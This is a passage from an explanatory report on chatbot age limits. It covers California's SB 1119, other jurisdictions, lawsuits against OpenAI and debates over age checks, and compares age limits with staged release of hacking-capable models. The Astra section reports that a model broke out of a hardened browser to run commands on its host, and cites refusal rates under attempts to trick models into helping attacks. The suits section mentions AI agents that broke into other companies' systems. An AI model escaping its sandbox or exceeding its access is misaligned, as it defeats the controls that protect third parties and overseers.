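SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, largely removes that advantage. Common Sense Media and OpenAI first proposed a ballot measure on the subject but halted it in favour of ordinary legislation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* records that the bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. OpenAI supported the bill, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

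The full text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives operators two ways to comply. They can determine a user's age from the signal that AB 1043 requires phones and app stores to send. If that is not possible, they must apply the standard in California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, which requires a company to have reasonably determined that a user is not a minor. Alternatively, they can give every user the protections meant for children.

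Websites receive no AB 1043 signal, so the fallback standard will apply when people use ChatGPT in a browser, and OpenAI will have to determine their ages itself. SB 1119 doesn't set an acceptable error rate. A model that misses 12% of minors might count as reasonable, and a birthdate box alone probably would not, but a court or the attorney general may have to decide both.

Few general chatbots could practically apply the children's defaults to every user. Those defaults include a limit of one hour per session and two hours a day, which the operator could lift only for users it actually knew to be adults. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day would have to prove their age or leave. A small homework app could more easily apply the limits to everyone.

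Developers that exclude minors must determine users' ages and publish a general description of how they do it, but they are exempt from the requirements for risk assessments, default settings and audits. This gives companies a new reason to set a minimum age of 18 instead of 13, so a law meant to make chatbots safer for teenagers may also reduce the number of chatbots that admit them. If Claude counts as a companion chatbot, the law would also require Anthropic to explain publicly how it keeps minors off Claude.

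SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors. The deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for Californian laws, but the replacement duties do not start until 1 July. For those six months, operators may owe minors fewer chatbot-specific protections than they do now, although the rules on suicide and self-harm stay in force.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the duty to determine age. The penalty could reach $50 million if an operator negligently failed to determine the ages of 10,000 Californian teenagers. Penalties require negligence or intent, so an operator that checks carefully and still misses some minors presumably pays nothing. Families can sue over crisis procedures, default settings and harmful replies, but they must show that the child suffered actual harm.

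### What SB 1119 would change in ChatGPT's teen mode

OpenAI supports the law, but ChatGPT for Teens may not yet comply with it. The table compares the law's defaults with the product as of December 2026.

| | SB 1119, from July 2027 | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off; limited exceptions from age 16 | On where available |
| Longest session | One hour | No limit, occasional reminders |
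| Daily total | Two hours | No limit |
| Who can change these defaults | A linked parent | The teenager, unless a linked parent sets them |
| Parent's power to block access | Required for under-16s | At chosen hours |
| Training on the teenager's conversations | Apparently barred | On by default |

The ban on training is an inference from SB 1119, which lets operators use a child's data only to provide the service the child requested, keep the child or the service safe, or comply with the law. Improving a future model does not obviously fit any of these purposes, though OpenAI could argue that it maintains the service.

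The time limits would affect few teenagers if OpenAI's average of under 15 minutes a day is right. They would matter most to the small group who talk for hours, and would give those users a new reason to link a parent's account or pass as an adult. Without a linked parent, nobody can change the defaults, so a 17-year-old would have to do one or the other to get a third hour or to have ChatGPT remember last week's conversation.

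When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law requires it to either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line, although news reports described alerting parents as mandatory. Once the operator knows that the child has seriously self-harmed in connection with the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. The law makes an exception to notice of a threat where telling the parent could put the child at risk of serious harm. This exception addresses the invented teenager with an abusive father in Common Sense Media's test, provided that a reviewer can spot such a case from the messages.

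The rules on what a chatbot may express go further than OpenAI's Model Spec. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming emotions, claiming a special understanding of the child, flattering excessively or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. They must also keep it from discouraging breaks, so it would be risky for a chatbot to tell a 13-year-old whose friends are worried, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

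Companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must have an outside auditor check their compliance by the start of 2029. The full reports will be confidential, but each company must publish a summary.

### Other states and Congress

Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that New York's S 9051 would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and let the state attorney general seek fines. Accurate age checks matter more under a ban than under SB 1119, because an adult mistaken for a minor loses the whole product, not just some features. How many products the ban covers depends on the definition of a companion. Washington State's HB 2225, like SB 243, requires disclosures and limits sexually explicit and other harmful material for minors.

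PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) cites a count of 464 bills introduced since 2025 in 49 states and the District of Columbia, covering chatbot safeguards and AI in areas such as healthcare. Most will never become law, but they help explain why OpenAI now asks for industry-wide rules.

The GUARD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would impose the strictest national age check. Chatbot providers would have to verify users' ages, disclose that their chatbots are not human, and keep minors from using companions that simulate relationships. Making sexually explicit chatbots available to children would be a crime. As introduced in October 2025, the bill did not accept a typed birthdate as proof of age. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026.

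Rival bills make its prospects uncertain. The CHATBOT Act would rely on parental controls, and the Youth AI Privacy Act would stop companies from training models on minors' data. In late June the House passed a package on children's online safety, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) noted that it differed from the Senate's versions. A Senate committee later advanced four bills, some covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".

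### Australia, Britain and the European Union

In September 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered codes that require a chatbot to check that a user is an adult before providing sexual, self-harm or similar material. A developer that blocks such material for everyone has much less to check, so the codes affect erotic companion chatbots more than homework tools. The codes are separate from Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media.

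Parliament wrote the UK's Online Safety Act mainly for social media, search engines and pornography sites, before most companion chatbots existed. The Act covers a chatbot that searches the web, lets users share its output with each other, or generates pornography. A companion that only chats with one person at a time can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, to all chatbot providers. Those duties would not by themselves set a minimum age.

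The EU has no minimum age for chatbots. The AI Act bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children, among others, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. A regulator would have to prove the distortion and the harm, which is far harder than proving that a company skipped an age check. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

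Italy has gone furthest within the EU, mostly by using the GDPR. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop using Italians' data. The authority found that the app had no way to check age and kept talking to users who revealed they were minors. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million and found that the age checks the company had since added were still deficient.

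Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because OpenAI did nothing to keep out children under 13. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added a button for confirming age and asked new Italian users for a birthdate. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including the lack of age verification. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

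Italy's record shows that a regulator can get a developer to act quickly when it threatens the whole service. But the age check OpenAI added within four weeks relied on users declaring their own age, and OpenAI didn't add age prediction until almost three years later.

### The French ruling

France tried to set a minimum age for social media by law and failed, at least for now. Parliament voted on 21 July 2026 to bar under-15s, starting with new accounts in September, but on 14 August the Constitutional Council struck down the law's central article as unconstitutional.

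Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports why France's Constitutional Council struck down the social media ban. The Council accepted protecting minors as a legitimate aim, but found the ban too general because it ignored differences between platforms' features, content and risks, and between minors themselves. It judged the restriction on free expression disproportionate. It also objected that every user would have to prove their age, while the law neither specified how nor included enough privacy safeguards. According to Journal de l'Economie's *Réseaux sociaux pour les moins de 15 ans* (2026), a new law is being prepared.

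The ruling concerned social media, but its reasoning would readily apply to a French law that barred teenagers from all chatbots. A rule like Australia's, which depends on what the chatbot can produce, would meet the first objection. A rule that named acceptable age-check methods and required the deletion of selfies and documents would partly meet the second. The litigation over Texas's app-store law centers on a similar concern.

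### The suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company of knowingly releasing an unsafe product. Part of the case concerns a gunman who allegedly sought advice from ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own states' courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Much of the argument resembles the states' earlier claims against Meta over teenagers and social media, which were settled in August.

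The suits rely on consumer-protection law and also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. The complaints are only partly about age. They also cover bad tax advice to adults, AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and the development of models that can improve themselves.

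A Hawaii mother had filed a proposed class action in federal court in San Francisco the day before. Her 12-year-old daughter used ChatGPT for homework and then sent it selfies because of her acne, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data*. Her 16-year-old son asked it for relationship advice and uploaded photos of himself. The class would include Americans who were under 18 when they accepted ChatGPT's terms and who provided data from November 2022 onwards. The suit asks for a share of OpenAI's equity, or its value in cash, in proportion to the data taken from each child.

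Oregon's suit of 17 November seeks at least $2.035 billion in damages, plus separate civil penalties for wilful violations. *Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work* (Megaw, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users in the state. The damages claim therefore comes to about $2,000 to $10,000 for each user of any age, which suggests that the figure is an opening position. Oregon also wants the court to order stronger age checks, and parental controls and alerts that work as advertised.

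No court appears to have ruled on the substance of any of these claims by late November.

### What the states and families would have to show

The states' main claim is that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe when it had reason to know otherwise. This kind of deception claim depends on whether a company's statements match its product, so the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The suits also cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. OpenAI may regard a minimum age as a limit on who can use the service, but a parent can easily read it as a judgement that the content suits a 13-year-old.

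Oregon relies heavily on Common Sense Media's tests of age prediction, alerts and crisis replies. The age prediction test cannot establish an error rate, but Oregon may not need one, because it has to persuade a court that a reasonable parent would have expected better based on OpenAI's promises. Similarly, OpenAI's explanation for the missing alerts may excuse the alert system but not the company's earlier description of it, which did not mention a delay.

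OpenAI attached warnings to its promises about age prediction and filters, which should help its defence for the period after it published those warnings. The warnings help less for the earlier years, when OpenAI mostly relied on users' stated ages.

Under this theory, a company that announces a teen mode, parental controls and alerts is easier to sue than one that offers teenagers nothing and promises little, because a state can check whether the announcements are true. The public-nuisance claim avoids this problem because it depends on harm, but harm is harder to prove than a false statement.

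The other claim is that OpenAI took children's data without proper consent and without trying hard enough to find out who was a child. For the 12-year-old in Hawaii, this argument resembles COPPA's rule on parental consent, which depends on what the company knows. Private individuals cannot sue under COPPA, so the family has to use other laws. According to the complaint, the girl asked ChatGPT what a normal weight was for her age, so she may well have told it how old she was. That could matter, but developers have so far been able to avoid the question of whether a statement in a chat gives the company knowledge if no employee or account system acted on it.

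COPPA does not protect her 16-year-old brother, so the argument for him seems to rely on OpenAI's own terms, which require a parent's permission for everyone under 18. The family's lead lawyer, Paul Yetter, objects that the company treats a child's click on "Continue" as proof of that permission. OpenAI's rule is stricter than federal privacy law for a 16-year-old, and the company may now regret writing it without any means of enforcing it.

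Because OpenAI uses age prediction to estimate which accounts belong to minors, it cannot easily argue that it did not know it was collecting their data. But an estimate that a user is under 18 does not show that OpenAI knew the user was under 13.

OpenAI disputes the allegations. It points to ChatGPT for Teens, says that no system is perfect, and argues that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many rivals lack. It also warns that lawsuits could push teenagers towards services with fewer protections. That is plausible, since teenagers can easily switch chatbots. It is a good argument to put to a legislature but a weaker answer to a deception claim, because a company can sell the safest product on the market and still exaggerate its safety.

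If several states win, their courts could order different age checks for the same product. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the Oregon suit partly by supporting industry-wide AI policies, and a single national rule would be better for the company than ten injunctions.

### Whether checks should be compulsory

Koh, a journalist at Singapore's Straits Times, argues in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (2026) that age checks should be mandatory. Companies let people chat without an account and never check the ages users enter, so the safeguards miss many of the minors they are meant for. Lim Sun Sun, a communication professor at Singapore Management University, wants regulators to extend mandatory checks to chatbots. Koh adds that without consistent rules, users will move to the chatbot with the fewest restrictions.

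The evidence mostly supports the complaint, since neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account checks detected Common Sense Media's testers when they posed as minors. But "never" is too strong for ChatGPT, whose age-prediction system can override a stated age.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, opposes compulsory age checks. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are copying age verification and bans from social media policy, where these measures cut children off from benefits without addressing specific risks. She also opposes time limits. Instead of checking every user, she proposes a "child flag" that a parent can switch on when setting up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the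 flag and block that content when it is on. She also proposes better parental controls and targeted safeguards, including rules for conversations about suicide.

One difference between chatbots and social media supports part of this argument. A chatbot reads what the user writes and can respond to a sign of danger in the same conversation, whatever the account's registered age. A safeguard inside the conversation can therefore protect a minor whom the age check missed, but only if it works, and ChatGPT's replies to young testers in crisis were unreliable.

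Teenagers have less reason to stay with a chatbot that introduces a strict age check than with a social network, where their friends are. Voluntary checks are therefore likely to be weaker for chatbots than for social media, because a company that adopts strict ones loses users. A legal mandate would narrow that gap among the large providers, though not for open-weight models that teenagers run on their own computers.

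Low adoption and the doubts about ChatGPT's alerts are also reasons not to rely on parental controls as the main defence. The child flag would be simpler because a parent would set it once for all apps and, unlike California's signal, for websites too. But a family that never sets up parental controls may not set the flag either.

Ambrose's strongest argument is the burden on adults. The rough comparison below uses the earlier assumption that 900 million adults and 100 million minors use ChatGPT. It also uses the results of Yoti's algorithm at a threshold of 25 in NIST's tests, and assumes that age prediction wrongly flags 5% of adults as minors.

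| | Age prediction, with checks for flagged users | A selfie from every user |
|---|---|---|
| Missed minors | 12 million | Fewer than 7 million |
| Adults asked to prove their age | 45 million | 900 million |
| Adults who then need a document | Some of the 45 million | About 81 million |

The upper limit of 7 million assumes that every minor passes as often as a 17-year-old, so the true figure would be lower if nobody cheated. Minors who use someone else's face or try repeatedly would raise it. On these figures, universal checks catch at least 5 million more minors each week but require 855 million more selfies from adults. Someone who puts great weight on each missed minor could still accept that, but for most purposes the benefit doesn't seem to justify the extra selfies, particularly while vendors keep the images even briefly.

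A compulsory age check need not require a selfie from everyone. SB 1119 makes developers responsible for determining age but lets them start with a signal that requires nothing from the user. Such a duty could also correct the incentive that COPPA and SB 243 give developers to avoid learning users' ages. ITIF's proposals would leave that incentive largely in place for any child without a flag.

Zhang Renwen, a communication scholar at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, proposes avoiding much of the problem by making youth safety filters the default for all users. This suits safeguards that place little burden on adults, such as crisis referrals and a ban on encouraging disordered eating, far better than it suits time limits and restrictions on fiction, for which developers still need to know who is an adult.

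Neither camp asks developers to publish how often their checks fail. SB 1119 requires them to describe how they identify children, and the auditors will examine their controls, but a company could meet both requirements without disclosing what share of minors it misses or what share of adults it wrongly flags. If California's attorney general asked for both figures at the same threshold, legislators elsewhere could judge whether voluntary detection had failed before deciding what should replace it.

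## How age limits compare with staged release

Developers also restrict their models for reasons unrelated to age. If a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, its developer may give it to a few users first and to more as evidence of safety comes in, a practice usually called staged release. An age limit looks similar, since it admits some people now and makes others wait. Critics of chatbots for teenagers sometimes reason in the same way. In October 2026, for example, Fowler called on OpenAI to make ChatGPT 18+ until it had fixed the teen mode.

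### GPT-2, the first well-known case

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing among the possible misuses. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and published a version about 8% of that size.

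OpenAI knew that other researchers could build something similar, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks. In May 2019 it published a version about a quarter of the full size, shared the larger ones with research partners, and called its approach "the gradual release of a family of models over time". Before each step it considered how easily people could produce coherent text with a model of that size, how soon others would match it, what misuse it could observe, and the demand for good uses.

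OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, after nine months of staged release. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down, so the last step seemed to add little risk. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector recognised only about 95% of the model's output, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. Other developers had meanwhile released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 any longer would have achieved little.

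### Trusted access to hacking skills

GPT-2's release stages differed mainly in model size, whereas stages in 2026 differ mainly in who the user is. Under trusted access, a developer offers a risky capability only to users it has vetted. Developers are most concerned about the ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them, which helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws.

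Anthropic first gave about 50 organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By June, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic chose those whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

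A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its safeguards sent some risky requests to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Vetted organisations could use the less restricted Mythos 5. The latest pair, from November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. ChatGPT's adult and teen versions differ in much the same way.

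OpenAI's gate depends on a published threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an unfinished model called Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. In one test, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

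OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company released Astra widely on 3 September, but at first limited its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Vetted users apply through Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. The table shows the tiers as OpenAI described them in late November 2026.

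| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Anyone whom the terms admit | Approved organisations, and approved individuals aged 18 or over | Approved organisations |
| Typical work | Reviewing and repairing code | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Advanced testing and research on flaws |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
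| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised hacking models | No access | No access | Access, with separate approval for the newest |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, the work they want to do and their security skills. OpenAI also weighs how much they could strengthen cybersecurity in general. A contract does not guarantee access. On a set of requests for advanced hacking work, GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the top tier, completed 95%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2% with Daybreak Blue.

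On 1 September OpenAI expected to extend Astra's advanced abilities to Daybreak Blue after the first testers. Almost three months later, Blue approval alone still did not reduce Astra's refusals. A planned expansion of access can take longer than users expect.

Daybreak itself has an age limit. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, so a 17-year-old cannot apply as an individual, even with a record of reporting software flaws.

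### Comparing the two kinds of limit

The table sets a typical age limit beside trusted access as OpenAI and Anthropic practise it.

| | Age limit | Staged release through trusted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who is mainly protected | The user | Third parties, such as a hospital whose software has flaws |
| What admits a person | A birthday, or an estimate of age | Proof of identity, a suitable purpose and good security |
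| What could admit everyone | A decision to lower the age | Stronger safeguards, or rivals' release of similar models |
| Whether it is meant to end | For each user, but not for the age group | Yes, for each capability |
| Cost of admitting the wrong person | Harm mostly to one minor | Possible harm to many people |
| Cost of refusing the right person | An adult loses features or an account | A defender repairs flaws more slowly |
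| Alternatives | Other chatbots, available at once | Few at first, more as other developers catch up |

Protecting users and protecting others overlap more than the table suggests. A teenager who gets help with a violent challenge may hurt a classmate, and emotional dependence on a chatbot can harm adults as well. The distinction still matters because most people accept that adults may take risks with their own wellbeing. This makes a limit that protects only the user hard to justify for adults, while one that protects other people can apply to everyone.

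Age limits and staged release treat unknown users in opposite ways because the relative harm of their errors differs. Under the earlier formula, a developer that considers missing a minor ten times as bad as misflagging an adult should restrict any account with more than about a 9% chance of belonging to a minor. If helping an attacker is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a defender, the developer should refuse anyone with more than about a 0.01% chance of being an attacker, and an ordinary account history cannot show that a stranger's risk is that low. So Daybreak refuses applicants until they supply evidence, while ChatGPT appears to accept a stated adult age until other evidence contradicts it.

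OpenAI also has a security measure that works more like age prediction. Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. As with age prediction, users don't apply for this treatment and may not know about it. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might block legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

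Vetting also gives the developer discretion that an age limit does not. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and selective access lets OpenAI and Anthropic control dangerous abilities while making money from them. A security firm that either company turns down may lose business to a competitor that got in. An age limit is a cruder test of whether someone can use a chatbot safely, but it applies equally to every 17-year-old, and none of them can lobby for an exception.

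### What people can use instead

Staged release is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to repair their software. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. Once attackers can download an equally capable open-weight model, vetting will mostly inconvenience defenders, and the developer has a good reason to end the restrictions, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

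An age limit doesn't provide a comparable delay, because other chatbots already admit teenagers. Open-weight models are another way around the limit, but running one takes some skill and a suitable computer, so a 13-year-old who wants help with an essay will seldom bother.

An age limit can still do some good when minors have easy alternatives. Suppose a limit stops 900 of 1,000 minors from using an unsuitable chatbot, and each one who gets through suffers a similar harm. If those 900 don't find something worse, the total harm falls by about 90%. A limit on hacking tools that stopped 900 of 1,000 would-be attackers could achieve much less, because the 100 who got past it would probably be the most skilled, and one of them might damage thousands of computers. So a limit on hacking tools has to stop nearly everyone, whereas an age limit can help even if it stops only the less determined minors.

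### Adult mode

OpenAI's postponed adult mode looks like a staged release that failed a safety test. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that verified adults would soon be able to use ChatGPT for erotica. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that the plan followed competitors such as xAI, which had already introduced sexualised companions.

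Most of the rest of this account comes from other outlets' summaries of the Wall Street Journal's March 2026 reporting. According to The Decoder, Altman announced the feature without warning his staff, a few hours after OpenAI introduced its council of outside advisers on wellbeing. In January the company briefed the council, and all eight members objected. They feared that erotica would make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get past the age checks. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

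OpenAI's employees had their own worries, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. The company was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child abuse or non-consensual sex. At one point, its age prediction system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder adds that internal concerns and technical difficulties played a part. Neither account shows that the 12% figure or the council's vote was decisive. The council objected about two months before the delay, and OpenAI carried on at first. OpenAI also defended its age prediction, telling the Journal that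 the system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. If the system's errors had caused the delay, OpenAI would have had reason to say so.

For Astra, OpenAI published the threshold, announced that the model might have crossed it, and described the safeguards that would allow a release. But for adult mode, it has not published what miss rate would be low enough for release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company is waiting for better age checks, a change in its priorities, or a time when the release would draw less attention.

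Trusted access also suggests a different design, which would ask only the adults who want erotica to prove their age. Suppose 10 million minors try to open adult mode. If age prediction were the only check and missed 12% of them, 1.2 million would get in. If those 1.2 million also had to pass a selfie check as strict as Yoti's at a threshold of 25, which passed 6.7% of 17-year-olds in NIST's tests, about 80,000 would get in. The real number would be higher, because minors who behave like adults may also look older, and some would borrow an adult's face. But the improvement would be large, and adults who do not want erotica would face no extra check. Adults who do want it would have to show a face or a document to an outside company, which many would find embarrassing.

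### Gemini and Character.AI

In 2023, Google opened its chatbot, then called Bard, first to adults and then to teenagers. In 2025, it added children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts. This order makes sense as a staged release, because Google began with the users who needed the least protection and added safeguards for each younger group.

Google's steps differ from GPT-2's in two ways. First, Google does not appear to have published a result that the teen version had to achieve before it opened, or one that would lead Google to close it again. Common Sense Media's "High Risk" ratings in 2025 did not lead Google to withdraw either version for minors. Second, the product still differs by age. Teenagers who got access in 2023 did not get the same version as adults, and 15-year-olds today still have extra filters. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, everyone could use the same model.

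Character.AI tightened its age limit in October 2025, giving under-18s about a month's notice that they would lose open-ended chat. A developer can also reverse a staged release if it still controls access to the model. Nobody could recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw it in a day. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations with the government's approval.

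Withdrawing an AI companion can hurt its users in a way that withdrawing a security tool doesn't. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in 2025, adults complained of losing friends and romantic partners, and almost six thousand people signed a petition to keep it, according to Nolan. OpenAI eventually brought the model back. Teenagers who had grown attached to a character may have felt a similar loss. A developer that is unsure whether companions are safe for teenagers therefore has a reason to wait before giving them access, since a later withdrawal would probably hurt the most dependent teenagers most.

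Meta's suspension of its AI characters for teenagers is the closest of these cases to a staged release, because the company said the suspension would last until a new version was ready. Character.AI removed a feature without naming a condition for its return.

### Identity checks for security and for age

The two kinds of limit increasingly use the same tools. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie before they could use "certain capabilities". According to TechRadar, it said the checks were meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. None of these reasons is specific to age. One clause in the privacy policy that took effect in July covers both purposes, letting Anthropic ask users of its consumer plans to verify their "age or identity" in certain circumstances. Techzine points out that the policy does not define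 those circumstances.

The new policy came out in the same month as the government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led some users to suspect that Anthropic wanted to check citizenship. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at the company, denied any connection with those models and said the change affected only a small subset of users. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* gives a practical reason to doubt the users' theory, since most American driving licences show a birthdate but not citizenship. Techzine suggested another motive, stopping foreign competitors from copying Claude's abilities through shared accounts, but Anthropic did not answer Techzine's questions.

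Anthropic seems to keep its age and identity checks separate in practice. It uses Yoti to check age and Persona to check identity. Anthropic says Persona holds the document and selfie on Persona's own systems. Press reports that treat the Persona check as an age check have probably confused the two. OpenAI also asks for a government ID from individuals who want trusted access to its hacking tools. Since September 2026, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which is a login credential tied to a physical device. Those without one return to standard access and can still use ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

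To enforce an age limit, a developer only has to learn that the user is over 18, and a zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that without a name. But for trusted access, the developer wants to know who the user is, so that it can investigate misuse and recognise a banned person who applies again. A developer cannot tell from a document what someone intends to do, so vetting continues after approval, whereas OpenAI stops checking an adult's age once they have passed a check. Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety, and OpenAI can restrict what approved users do and monitor how they use the tools.

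This creates a risk for users who hand over a passport to prove their age. A company that can use one identity check for several purposes may later be tempted to use the stored result for another. Gizmodo reports that Discord dropped a plan to use Persona for age checks after researchers found that Persona had compared users' biometric data with government watchlists. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping the age result in a separate system, deleting everything else, and stating each purpose in its own clause.

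### Are age limits a kind of staged release?

The case for seeing age limits as a form of staged release is that nobody knew in 2023 how chatbots would affect 14-year-olds. A developer could therefore reasonably start with adults, learn from their use, build protections and then open the product to teenagers. On this view, 18 is a provisional limit that developers should raise or lower as evidence comes in. Fowler's demand follows the same logic.

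The opposing case is that an age limit divides users permanently, and a staged release that kept the same people out indefinitely would be a ban on them. Users cannot gain or lose adult access through their behavior. There will always be new 15-year-olds, and few people would want them to have erotica even if safeguards improved and evaluations went well. In many places the law also sets the ages, so a developer could not remove the limit even if its own tests were reassuring.

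Trusted access is less temporary than this contrast implies. Anthropic has restricted every Mythos model since April, and the public still cannot use the newest one without its safeguards. The company intends to give more people access to the restricted abilities, and says hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need them. But each new model brings new risks, so some users may always be one release stage behind.

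The two accounts seem to me to describe different decisions, and each is right about one of them.

Developers can sensibly decide in stages whether to admit an age group, because the decision depends on how well the protections work and can change in either direction. Google and Character.AI have both changed theirs. Treating the group differently from adults after admission is closer to permanent. Developers may loosen or tighten the details of teen mode as evidence comes in, but 13-year-olds will still need some protections that adults can refuse.

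For the first decision, developers have copied the gradual opening of staged release but not its most useful part, a standard set in advance. OpenAI has published no equivalent of Astra's threshold for teenagers. One candidate is Common Sense Media's rule that a chatbot should recognise at least 95% of clear crises. A developer could choose a different number, as long as it did so before launch and said what it would do if the product fell short. ChatGPT for Teens also reached users gradually, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the rollout depended on good results from earlier users.

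A pilot with teenagers would be harder to run than one with security firms. Astra's hacking ability showed up in tests within weeks, while an effect on a teenager's friendships might take years to appear. Because the first participants would be children, the developer would also need informed consent from both them and their parents, and an outside body with the power to stop the trial. Golin's proposal to test parental alerts on a small group is a manageable start, because researchers could learn within months whether the families who received alerts were better off.
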